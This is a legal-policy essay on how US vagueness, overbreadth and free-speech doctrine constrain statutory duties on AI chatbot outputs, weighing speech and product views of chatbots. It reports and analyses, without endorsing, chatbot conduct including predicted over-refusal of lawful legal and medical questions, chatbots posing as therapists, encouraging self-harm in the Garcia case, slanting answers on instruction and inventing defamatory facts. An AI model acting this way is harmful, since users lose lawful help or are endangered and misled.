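# Writing legal duties on AI outputs that survive vagueness and overbreadth challenges

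## What an output duty is, and the constitutional tests it must pass

An output duty is a legal obligation on the developer or operator of an AI system to prevent that system from producing certain content. The systems at issue are generative models, which produce text, images or sound in response to a request, and especially chatbots, which converse with users. A legislature might require the company behind a chatbot to keep it from encouraging suicide, giving instructions for making a weapon or producing sexual images of children. Unlike older speech laws, which apply to the person who spoke or published, an output duty makes a company responsible for words that none of its employees wrote or read.

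Two parts of the United States Constitution limit how a legislature can write such a duty. Due process requires laws clear enough for people to follow. The First Amendment forbids government, including states and cities, to abridge the freedom of speech. A company that objects to a new duty can sue before anyone enforces it and ask for a preliminary injunction, a court order that stops enforcement while the case goes on. *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), a decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, requires the company to show that it will probably win, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, and that fairness and the public interest favour the order. The order rests on a prediction of the outcome and does not decide the case.

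Suppose a state enacts this invented clause: "a developer shall prevent harmful outputs". The statute contains no definitions or exceptions, and the state's attorney general can sue for a civil penalty for each violation. Lawyers would challenge the clause as too vague and too broad, and courts apply a different test to each challenge.

### Vagueness

The standard account of vagueness comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972). A vague law has two faults. First, it does not give people of ordinary intelligence a reasonable chance to learn what it prohibits, so it can trap those who meant to obey. Second, it lacks explicit standards, which leaves basic policy choices to police officers, judges and juries, who decide case by case and can treat people they dislike differently. Where a vague law touches speech, people who are unsure what it prohibits also avoid saying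 lawful things, which lawyers call the chilling effect.

The invented clause has both faults. A developer cannot tell whether "harmful" covers an accurate history of a famous poisoning, a strict diet plan, a bleak short story or a cruel joke about a senator. The attorney general cannot tell either, and so can decide what counts as harmful, possibly after learning which company produced the output.

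A law that uses vague words can survive a vagueness challenge if its other terms limit what it forbids. In 1969, Richard Grayned joined about 200 people marching beside a high school in Rockford, Illinois, after the principal took no action on Black students' complaints. The city fined him under an ordinance that forbade anyone next to a school in session to willfully make a "noise or diversion" that "disturbs or tends to disturb" its work. The U.S. Supreme Court thought the question was close but upheld the ordinance. "Noise" and "diversion" were vague on their own, but the city had to prove that the noise was incompatible with normal school activity, that it caused the disruption and that the person acted willfully. The ban also applied only next to a school and only while it was in session. The phrase "tends to disturb" troubled the justices, but they accepted it because Illinois courts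 had read similar wording in a Chicago ordinance to require an imminent threat, and they expected the same reading here. The invented clause has none of these limits, though a drafter could add a counterpart to each.

A year earlier, in *Coates v. City of Cincinnati* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court had struck down an ordinance with no such limits. Cincinnati had made it a crime for three or more people to gather on a sidewalk and "conduct themselves in a manner annoying to persons passing by". Ohio's highest court had defended "annoying" as a word that everyone understands and had said that guilt did not depend on how sensitive each complainant was. It never explained whether the sensitivity that counted was the officer's, the judge's or that of a hypothetical reasonable person. Because different things annoy different people, the majority concluded that the ordinance set no standard of conduct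 at all, rather than a loose one.

"Harmful" leaves the same gap, because it does not specify who must be harmed, who judges the harm, or how severe it must be. A defender of the clause can still draw on Justice White's dissent in *Coates*. White observed that anyone would know that assault, or blocking the pavement, annoys passers-by. The ordinance therefore had a clear core, and the record did not show what the defendants had done. Similarly, a chatbot that coaches a suicidal teenager through a method is harmful on any reading. But White accepted that a defendant may challenge a statute that regulates speech as such for its effect on other people, even if the statute clearly covers the defendant's own conduct. He voted to uphold the Cincinnati ordinance because it regulated conduct. A clause about outputs concerns what a text or picture contains, so the dissent helps its defenders only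 if a court first decides that a model's outputs are not speech.

How much vagueness a court will tolerate depends on who must obey the law and what they stand to lose. The scale comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside, Hoffman Estates* (1982). An Illinois village required a licence to sell any item "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs", and a shop that sold pipes and rolling papers near books on growing marijuana sued before the village had enforced the rule. The court set out several considerations:

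- Economic rules get a looser test, because their subject is often narrower and because a business can be expected to read the law before it acts. It can also ask the regulator what a term means.
- Civil penalties get more tolerance than criminal ones, since a mistake costs less.
- A state-of-mind requirement, meaning that the defendant must have intended or known something, can make up for some unclear wording.
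- A law that interferes with free speech or association gets a stricter test. The court called the threat to constitutional rights perhaps the most important factor.

The village won in *Hoffman Estates*. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a challenger to a law that reaches no constitutionally protected conduct must show that the law is vague in every application, and this shop plainly sold some of the listed goods. The ordinance survived even though the attorney who drafted it, the village president and the police chief had given confused testimony about which items it covered. The Court reviewed a loitering ban more strictly in *Chicago v. Morales* (1999), where a plurality contrasted the *Hoffman Estates* ordinance, a business regulation with a state-of-mind requirement, with Chicago's criminal law, which had no such requirement. Rice, in *Reforming Variable Vagueness*, describes the doctrine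 as tiered review, in which a court first classifies the law and then applies the matching degree of strictness.

The invented clause is hard to classify. It regulates companies with legal departments and carries only civil penalties, which points to the looser test. But there are also reasons to apply the stricter test, because the clause regulates words and images and imposes strict liability, meaning that a developer is liable regardless of state of mind, whether careful or reckless. It is disputed whether a chatbot's reply is the developer's speech, speech its user has a right to receive, or a product feature, and the answer will largely determine how clear the clause has to be.

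### Content, scrutiny and unprotected speech

If outputs are speech, a court must next ask whether the law's burden on them is content-based. The Ninth Circuit explained in 2026 that a law is content-based if it applies to particular speech because of its topic, idea or message. A law with neutral wording is also content-based if the state cannot justify it without referring to what the speech says. The invented clause is content-based on almost any reading, since nobody can decide whether an output is harmful without looking at its content. A limit on how long a minor may use a chatbot in one sitting, whatever the subject, would be much easier to defend as content-neutral.

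How a court classifies a law usually decides the case. Content-based laws face strict scrutiny, which requires the state to prove that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would achieve this. Content-neutral laws, and laws that burden protected speech only incidentally, face intermediate scrutiny. The state then needs an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and the law may not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The Congressional Research Service, in *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites*, notes that the two tests sound alike but that strict scrutiny is very difficult to satisfy in practice.

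Both tests appear in the Ninth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), an earlier case between the same parties about a different California law, on social media addiction. That law required platforms, by default, to hide like and share counts on posts from minors and to keep minors' accounts private. The court found the rule on like counts content-based, applied strict scrutiny and held it probably unconstitutional, because California had less restrictive ways to protect young people's mental health. The private-account rule was not content-based and survived intermediate scrutiny. The court also rejected the argument that "addictive feed" was a vague and loaded phrase. The phrase may be loaded, but the statute defines it by whether posts are selected based on information about the user, and a platform can check whether its software does that.

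These tests do not apply to speech that the First Amendment does not protect. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court listed obscenity, defamation, fraud, incitement and speech integral to criminal conduct among the unprotected categories. Child sexual abuse material is also unprotected, because the market for it is bound up with the abuse of the children shown. True threats, the subject of *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), are unprotected too. *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025) confirmed that laws confined to unprotected speech need only a rational basis, the most lenient review. In that case the court upheld a Texas law that made pornographic websites check their visitors' ages. It applied intermediate scrutiny because the material was obscene for minors but lawful for adults, so the law burdened protected speech only incidentally. This reasoning supports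 only a narrow set of child-safety laws, since sexual material is the only kind of content that is unprotected for minors and protected for adults.

*Stevens* makes it very hard for a legislature to add "harmful AI outputs" to the list of unprotected categories. Congress had made it a crime to create, sell or possess depictions of animal cruelty for commercial gain, and Robert Stevens was sentenced to 37 months for selling videos of dogfights and of pit bulls attacking other animals. The government asked the U.S. Supreme Court to treat such depictions as unprotected, and proposed identifying new categories by weighing the value of the speech against its harm to society. The court called that proposal "startling and dangerous". It reasoned that the First Amendment already reflects a judgement that the benefits of free speech outweigh its harms, and that the government may not revisit that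 judgement whenever some kind of speech seems worthless. The court left room only for categories that have been unprotected throughout history but that no court has yet identified. A harm that arrived with chatbots can hardly meet that condition on its own. Much of what worries legislators about chatbots, such as cruelty, flattery of delusions or bad advice about food, falls into no existing category unless it also amounts to something like fraud or incitement.

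### Overbreadth and the facial challenge

A law is overbroad if it forbids a substantial amount of protected speech compared with what it may lawfully forbid. A company can raise overbreadth in a facial challenge, where it asks the court to block the law as written. In an as-applied challenge, it asks the court to block the law only for its own conduct. The line between the two is not always clear. According to the Congressional Research Service report *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC*, they differ mainly in the breadth of the remedy, and a party that wants relief for others must meet the facial standard to that extent.

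In most areas of law, that standard is nearly impossible to meet, since the challenger must show that the law has no valid application or no plainly legitimate reach. The standard is easier in speech cases because an overbroad law can deter people from speaking even if they never go to court. Overbreadth does not apply to commercial speech, however, so a developer could not use it to defend a chatbot's sales talk.

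In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court explained how courts should judge a First Amendment challenge to an entire law. A court must first determine which activities, by which actors, the law covers. It must then decide which applications violate the First Amendment, and it may strike down the whole law only if these substantially outweigh the constitutional ones. The case concerned Florida and Texas laws that restricted how social media platforms remove and rank posts. Both sides had argued as if the laws governed only Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage, but the justices wondered whether they also governed direct messages, Gmail's spam filter, customer reviews on Etsy and payments on Venmo. Neither appeals court had compared the constitutional and unconstitutional applications, so the Supreme Court vacated both decisions and sent the cases back.

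Under this method, a judge reading the invented clause would start with the word "developer", which might cover a firm with a companion chatbot, a bank with a customer-service assistant, a hospital with a tool that drafts notes and a student who publishes a small model. "Outputs" would include computer code, translations and pictures. The judge would then separate outputs the state may forbid, such as child sexual abuse material or a message that forms part of a fraud, from those it may forbid only if the ban passes strict scrutiny, such as a crime novel, a history of terrorist bombings, a frank answer about drug overdoses or an insult to the governor. The protected material would very probably outweigh the rest, since nothing in the clause ties "harmful" to an unprotected category.

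The challenger bears the heavy burden of proving all this. In the 2026 case, about California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, the Ninth Circuit lifted an injunction against the entire statute. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, had focused on companies that publish content and had not shown how the law would apply to ride-sharing, ticketing or payment services that children might also use. The judges conceded that requiring a full survey might be unrealistic, but they required it anyway. A sweeping law can therefore be harder to block as a whole than a narrow one, because the challenger must examine more applications.

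Vagueness and overbreadth often occur together, because a court deciding how much a law covers counts the doubtful applications as well as the certain ones. But they are separate defects, and fixing one may not fix the other.

The statute in *Stevens* shows that a clear law can be overbroad. It covered depictions in which someone intentionally "maimed, mutilated, tortured, wounded, or killed" a living animal, if the act was illegal where the seller sold the depiction or the owner possessed it. The U.S. Supreme Court gave "wounded" and "killed" their ordinary meaning, so the statute reached hunting magazines and hunting videos, because the District of Columbia bans hunting and the magazines are sold there. Hunting magazines alone brought in an estimated $135 million a year, against about $1 million for the "crush videos" of animals being tortured that Congress had in mind. An exception for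 works of "serious" value did not save the statute, since most speech has no serious value but is still protected. The government promised to prosecute only extreme cruelty, but the Court would not uphold an unconstitutional law merely because officials promised to use it responsibly. Similarly, replacing "harmful" in the invented clause with "describes a method of killing" would make the clause clearer but outlaw most detective fiction.

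One provision of the California statute in the 2026 case is an example of a narrow law that is vague. It barred businesses from using a child's personal information in a way they knew, or had reason to know, was "materially detrimental" to the child's physical health, mental health or well-being. The provision covered only the use of data, and the trial judge had found no likely First Amendment violation in it, but the Ninth Circuit kept it blocked for vagueness. California offered easy cases, such as using a child's data to put the child in touch with an abuser. The judges answered that the statute gave no guidance on the hard cases, which were sleep loss, distraction and hurt feelings. The words "reason to know" did not help, because a business cannot know that it is causing an undefined detriment.

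In a single opinion, the broad challenge to the whole act failed for lack of a record, while the challenge to a few undefined words succeeded without any survey of ride-sharing apps. Undefined words are the more immediate danger for a legislature that wants its output duty to last. Arkansas's Act 901, which ties a platform's liability to harms its users suffer, raises the same difficulty with using harm as a standard.

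### One utterance and millions of responses

Courts developed these tests in cases about people who had done one thing, such as march past a school or sell a video. A person on trial for a single utterance chose the words, knew roughly who would hear them, and can argue about the sentence in its setting. The developer of a chatbot chooses training data, written instructions and filters. The system then composes a new reply to each request, often a different one when the request is repeated, and the developer is responsible for millions of replies that nobody at the company saw in advance. Because the developer cannot weigh each reply, it has to turn the legal standard into a general rule beforehand and apply it to every conversation, so an unclear word in the statute becomes a filter that blocks thousands of lawful replies.

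The Ninth Circuit faced a similar problem with the phrase "best interests of children". Family courts apply a "best interests" test every day, but to one child, with a full record of that child's circumstances. California had asked businesses to apply it in advance to every child who might use a service. On a related provision about manipulative design, the judges noted that a business whose product had millions of young users could be liable whenever any one of them suffered a harm that a regulator considered material. Read literally, "prevent" in the invented clause likewise makes a single bad reply among millions a violation, however good the developer's precautions were.

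Scale can also count against the developer. A company that can test its system, keep logs and consult a regulator resembles the businesses that the U.S. Supreme Court in *Hoffman Estates* expected to cope with some imprecision. In *Moody*, the Court recognised the millions of daily choices behind some social media feeds as expression, but those were choices about which posts to carry, made under policies the platforms had written. A developer that claims the same protection for its model's replies has to explain what it was expressing in sentences it did not choose and, in many cases, would have preferred the system never to produce.

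## The view that duties should reach only speech that is already unlawful

Some free-speech lawyers think a chatbot's replies are protected speech even if nobody at the company chose the words, so a developer does not have to explain what it was expressing in each sentence. On this view, a legislature may order a developer to prevent an output only where the law could already punish a person for saying the same thing, as with fraud, defamation or a true threat.

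Much of this argument developed around *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage, to treat a chatbot's replies as speech. In its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, urged her to let an appeals court decide the question. Two digital-rights groups, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), did the same in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025). The fullest statement of the view is Barthold's *AI + 1A* (2026), a paper for the technology think tank TechFreedom.

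All of them worry about political control. FIRE asks what, if outputs are not speech, would stop a government from forbidding chatbots to criticise officials, or from requiring them to leave the Tuskegee Airmen out of a student's research on the military. Barthold points to Chinese models, whose developers train them on data vetted by the Communist Party, and asks readers to imagine the American party they like least having the same power.

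Supporters of this view rely on the rights of people, and none claims that software has rights. They argue that these rights protect the developer's choices, the user's reading and the user's own writing.

### The developer's choices

CDT and EFF describe the choices a developer makes in building a chatbot. The developer selects the text and images the model learns from and often has staff label them. To build a filter against sexual images, for example, employees label training pictures as sexual or nonsexual, and the finished system reflects their judgements. Most developers also write a model specification, a set of rules for what the model should and should not do. OpenAI's included a rule against giving detailed steps for making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

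In reinforcement learning, people then compare and grade the system's replies by a standard the company sets, which might favour plain language or one side of a contested subject. Finally, a system prompt gives the chatbot standing instructions. CDT and EFF give the example of the chatbot on the social network X, which brought up allegations of "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. They write that it did so because programmers had told it to emphasise those allegations.

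The legal scholar Peter Salib thinks that none of this makes the replies anyone's speech. Video game makers design a game to convey something in particular, but developers build systems like ChatGPT to produce almost anything, including opinions they have never considered and would not endorse. A model's answer, he argues, no more expresses its creator's thoughts than a child's speech expresses her parents'. *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* (Volokh, 2024) recounts that four justices of the U.S. Supreme Court raised a related doubt in *Moody v. NetChoice*. Justice Barrett asked whether a platform's owners make an expressive choice when they leave it to an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts. Justice Alito, joined by two colleagues, asked whether decisions that even a system's programmers cannot explain are as expressive as human ones.

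FIRE answers that developers do not simply hand the job to the model, since they train it in what to count as hateful. Barthold answers that a test of human choice would strip protection from works that plainly have it. Jackson Pollock did not know where each drop of paint would land, and no librarian knows every opinion on the shelves. He relies most on *Hurley* (1995), in which the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the right of a Boston parade's organisers to exclude an LGBT group, although they had admitted almost everyone else and had not edited what the marchers said. On Barthold's reading, the organisers would have had the same protection if they had excluded nobody. CDT and EFF add the example of ELIZA, an early chatbot. Its programmer, Joseph Weizenbaum, wrote a rule that answered any mention of "my mother" with a question about the rest of the family, but he could not foresee every reply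 because many quoted the user.

These comparisons support the argument only in part. Pollock looked at the canvas before he sold it, and the organisers knew which groups had applied to march, whereas a developer sees almost none of its system's replies before users do. The majority in *Moody* also did not address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour without applying the platform's own content standards. The developer's claim is therefore strongest where a reply carries out the developer's decision, such as a refusal to explain weapon-making or a deliberate political slant. It is weakest where a reply breaks the developer's own rules, because a company that has instructed its model never to encourage suicide, for example, can hardly call such encouragement its message. Legislators mostly worry about replies that break the rules in this way.

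### The user's right to receive information

Barthold himself puts the developer's rights last. At a September panel of the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), he began with the listener and said he brought up the companies third on purpose. Volokh also thinks the listener's interest is probably the strongest ground for protection.

The main precedent is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). Federal law let the Post Office withhold foreign communist propaganda unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont wanted to receive *Peking Review* without returning the card, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for him. *The Listener's First Amendment* (Dobson Santiago 2026) highlights Justice Brennan's concurrence, which reasoned that the foreign governments' doubtful constitutional claims as senders did not matter because the addressees were asserting their own rights.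 In *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy* (1976), the Court protected advertisements for drug prices largely because customers had a keen interest in the information. Volokh adds that Americans have a right to read Aristotle, although dead people have no constitutional rights.

The objection still applies, because people wrote the propaganda, the price lists and the *Politics*. Alexander Tsesis, in a discussion on Stanford Law School's *The Declaration In the Age of General Purpose AI* (2026), resists extending listeners' rights to machine output, arguing that the First Amendment exists to protect human expression and self-government. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, replies that courts have never required a human author. Courts ask whether the material communicates something, and they have protected recipes, instruction manuals, computer code and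 the scenes a video game generates during play. Dobson Santiago accepts that a listener needs something worth hearing, so a court would have to ask whether the words on the screen carried meaning, which is easier than asking whether a machine can speak.

The argument from listeners' rights is the best answer to the objection because it does not depend on finding a speaker. If a state blocked a chatbot's accurate answer about eviction, the tenant who asked would lose the same information whether a person or a machine had written it. But the argument extends the precedents to a new situation, and no appeals court had ruled on it when the *Garcia* case settled in January 2026. It also proves less than some of its supporters want, because the listener cases establish that the First Amendment applies, but a court must still decide how much protection it gives. Advertisements get less protection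 than political pamphlets, and readers have no right to receive libel.

### The user's own expression

People also use chatbots to speak. When someone asks for a poem about trees, or for a polite email asking a neighbour to turn the music down, CDT and EFF regard the chatbot as a tool and the result as mainly the user's expression. FIRE gives the example of a candidate who cannot afford campaign staff and drafts leaflets with AI. If the state were free to ban the tool's output, incumbents could shut out such challengers. Volokh compares chatbots with cameras. Courts protect people who film the police in public, even though they are not yet speaking, because the film is material for later speech.

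Salib answers that a user chooses the question but not the reply, which is no more the user's speech than another person's answer would be. The Knight First Amendment Institute, in *Of Slop and Swarms*, asks whether courts might borrow the U.S. Copyright Office's approach, which protects only the human contribution to a work made with AI. Under that approach, the leaflet would be the candidate's speech to the extent that the candidate shaped it.

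CDT and EFF stretch the argument furthest with the example of a journalist who had a long exchange with Microsoft's chatbot, in which it declared that it wanted to be free. They say his prompts implicitly told the chatbot to play that part, so the replies reflected his wish to create speech with that meaning, even though he had not noticed giving the instruction. It is hard to see how he was expressing a meaning that he was astonished to read, and harder still to see how a distressed teenager expresses a reply that recommends self-harm. The user's own expression is a good reason to protect drafting tools but a poor reason to protect companion chatbots, which converse as a friend or a fictional character.

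### Borrowing definitions from existing law

If AI replies are speech, a drafter should start from offences and torts that courts have already upheld. FIRE's *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026) points out that existing law covers fraud, forgery, defamation and discrimination, with or without AI, and holds the person who commits the act responsible. A duty that borrows one of these definitions is less open to a vagueness challenge, because judges have spent decades settling what the words mean, and less open to an overbreadth challenge, because the definition is already confined to speech that the state may punish.

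This approach works only if the legislature is careful about which laws it borrows and how it copies them. The animal-cruelty statute in *United States v. Stevens* was already law when the U.S. Supreme Court struck it down. A drafter who copies the definition of fraud but leaves out the intent to deceive has written a new and much wider prohibition. The view therefore requires that the duty reach no speech beyond the definition it borrows.

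A general standard of harm would reach much speech that is now lawful. A New York bill, S 5668, would fine the provider of a chatbot when a "misleading" or "harmful" reply results in demonstrable harm to the user. FIRE's *Same old playbook, new target* objects that the state could then punish true replies that someone found hurtful. The larger fear is that developers would refuse lawful questions whenever an answer might bring a fine, because refusing carries no penalty.

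Barthold finds the legal basis for this over-compliance argument in *Smith v. California* (1959). Los Angeles had convicted a bookseller of possessing an obscene book under an ordinance that did not require him to know what was in it. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It reasoned that a bookseller liable for the contents of every book would stock fewer books, including lawful ones, and the public would lose access to them. Barthold uses the case against the argument that users have a right only to whatever outputs are left once the state has regulated the developer. But *Smith* does not go as far as his paper sometimes suggests. It rules out liability without knowledge, so its holding does not cover a seller who knows what he is selling.

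Barthold applies the argument to several measures on professional advice and mental health. A New York bill, S7263, would bar chatbots from giving any "substantive response" that would amount to practising law, medicine or another licensed profession. He expects a cautious company to block explanations of a statute, surveys of treatment options and lists of questions to take to a doctor, and he thinks people who cannot afford a professional would lose most. Utah's HB 452 puts extra duties on chatbots that hold conversations resembling therapy, and he predicts that they would refuse to talk when personal subjects come up. California's SB 243 requires companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing suicide-related content. He similarly objects that the safest course for the company is to end the conversation at the first sign of trouble, which may be the worst moment for the user.

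These are predictions. Neither Barthold nor FIRE counts lawful answers that a chatbot stopped giving because of a statute, and the effect would be hard to isolate because companies already instruct many chatbots to avoid political figures, wars and sex, though no law requires it. Still, judges have long acted on the same inference. FIRE cites *Davidson v. Time Warner* (1997), in which a Texas court refused to hold a record company responsible for what its listeners did. The judge wrote that a duty to police recordings would leave on sale "only the most bland, least controversial music".

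### Harms that fit no existing category

Existing categories of unlawful speech are hard to apply to AI because legislators and judges designed them for human speakers. Incitement and threats depend on what the speaker intended or consciously disregarded. A chatbot has no intentions that the law recognises, and its developer usually does not know that the conversation is taking place. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin state the problem in the title of their article *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions*, which Grimmelmann's *AI and Defamation* lists among the main writings on the subject. Volokh concedes that a statute punishing only the purposeful spread of information that helps criminals would not cover an AI company unless its employees wanted the crimes to happen.

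The First Amendment protects sexual images of children that are wholly computer-generated and not obscene, according to *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability*, an essay from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank. Its author wants the Supreme Court to reconsider that rule. Mei (2026), in *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, surveys nonconsensual sexual images and political misinformation and concludes that the established exceptions to First Amendment protection fit neither well. Mei agrees with Barthold about what current doctrine requires but deplores the result, a First Amendment that operates as "a generalized veto on governance itself".

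First Amendment defenses may determine whether the people harmed can recover anything. One widow says that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband at Florida State University. She has told a federal court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI from her suit, as Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports. Even Dobson Santiago, who supports listeners' rights, warns that if those rights triggered heightened scrutiny of every rule about chatbots, the mother who sued in *Garcia* and every plaintiff after her would lose.

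The first reply is that existing fault rules reach companies more often than critics suppose. Volokh gives the example of a chatbot that invents a crime and attributes it to a real person. A public figure who sues for libel must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded that possibility. A developer will rarely know about the falsehood until someone reports it. Once the victim has done so, Volokh thinks a court could hold the developer liable for the next repetition if it took no reasonable steps to prevent it. A private person may need to prove only negligence, for instance by showing that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the error.

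Defamation suits over AI outputs have had modest results so far. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT named him as an embezzler. A Georgia judge ruled for the company in 2025, partly because Walters could show neither negligence nor actual malice. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck is now suing Google, and *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) examines his "sensational" theory of how to prove actual malice.

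For harms that no such rule covers, defenders of this view reply that American law leaves the same gap for every other medium. FIRE cites *Zamora v. Columbia Broadcasting System* (1979), in which a Florida court refused to hold a television network liable when a boy blamed its violent programmes for his crimes. Volokh describes a Ninth Circuit decision that rejected negligence and product liability claims against the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia whose errors had allegedly misled readers about deadly species. The court left room for claims of fraudulent or intentional misrepresentation. Barthold notes that tort law does not usually hold one person liable for another's suicide unless they had a special relationship, such as custody. He would allow a claim that a chatbot actively facilitated a suicide, but would set a high bar for proving it.

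The reply is persuasive for falsehoods that a system repeats, but much less so for private conversations. Unlike a television programme, a chatbot can answer the user, remember what he said yesterday and adapt to his mood. A notice rule can stop a system from repeating an invented accusation after someone complains. It does nothing for a user whose family makes the first complaint after his death, unless earlier complaints about similar conversations count as knowledge.

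### What this view would accept

Barthold would allow some duties that go beyond existing offences. He would let a state forbid chatbots from falsely claiming a professional licence or misleading people into relying on them instead of a doctor. He accepts a Michigan bill's ban on sexually explicit exchanges with minors. He is also open to the idea that a ban on persuading a minor to commit suicide and a duty to refer users in crisis to a helpline could pass strict scrutiny, though he objects to letting private plaintiffs enforce the helpline duty. FIRE asks that any new law be "narrow, precise, and focused on actionable conduct".

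Volokh's account of notice supplies the parts for a clause that would satisfy most of this camp. An invented example, limited to defamation, might read:

> If a person notifies a developer in writing that its system has made a false statement of fact about that person, and the statement is defamatory under the law of this state, the developer shall take reasonable measures to prevent the system from repeating it. A developer violates this section only if it knows the statement is false and fails to take such measures, and the system then repeats the statement to someone else. This section does not require a measure that would block truthful statements about the person, and it creates no duty concerning any other output.

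The definition comes from state libel law, as does the treatment of parody and opinion. Requiring knowledge addresses the objection in *Smith*, and the developer has to deal with one identified sentence rather than guess what a category covers. Truthful statements are excepted because the easiest way to comply would be to stop the system from discussing the person at all. A state could use the same form for nonconsensual pornographic images. Volokh thinks developers should be liable for those, too, only if they knew of the problem and failed to take reasonable measures that would not unduly interfere with lawful material.

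A strict reader of FIRE might ask why the state needs the clause, since a libel court could reach the same result without it. The clause is useful in practice because a developer would know, before anyone sued, how it had to handle a complaint. It would not cover a reply that affirms a delusion or coaches a frightened user towards self-harm, because such a reply need not contain a false statement about anyone.

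## The view that chatbots are products and a duty of reasonable care is enough

A reply that coaches a frightened user towards self-harm may match no existing speech offence. Lawyers who regard chatbots as products do not think it needs to. They start from the ordinary rule that a company selling something to the public must take reasonable care not to injure people with it. On this view a legislature need not list forbidden sentences, any more than it lists every way in which a brake can fail, and a clause can be very short. An invented example might read:

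> A developer shall use reasonable care to protect users from foreseeable harm caused by its system.

A duty of reasonable care does not punish a careful company for one bad reply among millions, as "a developer shall prevent harmful outputs" would. Its survival in court depends on whether outputs count as a product or as speech, and on whether "reasonable care" is clear enough in a statute. If outputs are a product, courts apply the looser vagueness test for business regulation, and a developer cannot raise overbreadth.

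### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The ruling that supporters cite most came from a lawsuit by Megan Garcia of Florida. Joel Thayer's *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* (2026), an essay for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, sets out her account. In April 2023 her son Sewell Setzer III, then 14, downloaded Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play characters. He talked to figures from *Game of Thrones* and to chatbots posing as licensed therapists. He withdrew to his room, left the school basketball team and fell behind in class. On a therapist's advice his parents took his phone away, but he found it, sent a last message to one of the characters and killed himself in February 2024.

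Garcia sued the developer, Character Technologies, for wrongful death, negligence, defective design and deceptive practices, and also sued Google. Character Technologies asked the judge to dismiss the case. At this stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim. The company argued that the First Amendment barred the suit because damages would interfere with its users' right to receive what the chatbots wrote.

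In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the claims. She let the company rely on its users' rights, but at that early point in the case she was "not prepared" to treat the chatbots' output as speech, because she thought the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count. Thayer stresses her use of Justice Barrett's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*. Barrett reasoned that an algorithm that removes posts favouring some position carries out its owner's decision to exclude a message. Conway wrote that the same might not be true of AI, especially a system built on a language model.

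She ruled more firmly on the product question. She treated the app as a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, such as a failure to confirm users' ages, but not so far as they arose from ideas or expression within it. That left open the hardest question, how to treat a message encouraging suicide, which could be a defect, expression or both.

Garcia, Character Technologies and Google settled in January 2026, before any trial. Supporters of the product view therefore have a provisional decision by one trial judge, which binds no other court. They can cite it to show that a company has to argue for First Amendment protection, but not as a holding that chatbot outputs are not speech.

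### Speech without a speaker

Peter Salib goes further than Conway was willing to. He argues that neither the developer nor the user is expressing anything in a chatbot's reply, and the system itself has no constitutional rights. On his account, a state that restricts the reply therefore abridges nobody's speech and can regulate chatbots for safety much as it regulates other goods.

In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026), the communication scholar Martin Hilbert draws on Austin and Levy's related test of "speech certainty", under which a speaker must know what she said when she said it. A programmer who writes out every rule knows what the program will produce, but an engineer who trains a language model does not, and she cannot find out by testing every input. Hilbert estimates that GPT-4 has about 10 to the power of 640,000 possible full-length prompts. He is less sure that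 people meet the test, since brain activity often precedes the conscious intention to act by a few hundred milliseconds.

All of this depends on the premise that speech needs a speaker, which lawyers who defend listeners' rights reject.

The product view has a second difficulty, which is internal to it. Hilbert thinks companies should be responsible for outputs because people make deliberate choices at every stage, from choosing what training rewards to deciding whether to monitor for harm after release. Each company involved owes a duty of care in proportion to how specific its choices were and how foreseeable the result was. But CDT and EFF cite nearly the same choices as evidence that a model's replies are expression. It seems inconsistent to hold a company at fault for a reply because it was foreseeable while denying that the reply is the company's speech because it was unpredictable.

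Both claims can be true. A company can foresee that some replies will be dangerous without knowing what any one of them will say, just as a bottler can foresee that a few bottles in a million will explode. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of psychosis or mania, and Hilbert applies that rate to 900 million weekly users to get 630,000 people. Negligence law requires foresight of this general kind, while the test for expression is whether someone meant to convey a message.

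### Regulating software for what it does

Courts have been separating the message in software from its function since the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, but federal export rules required him to get a licence first. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) recounts that a federal trial court agreed with him that code communicates ideas among researchers. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit did not extend that reasoning to object code, the version that only instructs a machine. The case left no binding precedent, and Mark and Scher write that courts have since looked at how functional the software is.

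The clearest example is *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), in which the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, upheld an order barring a website from posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The judges agreed that the code was speech, but they treated the order as content-neutral and applied intermediate scrutiny because it targeted what the program did when someone ran it, regardless of what the code conveyed to a reader.

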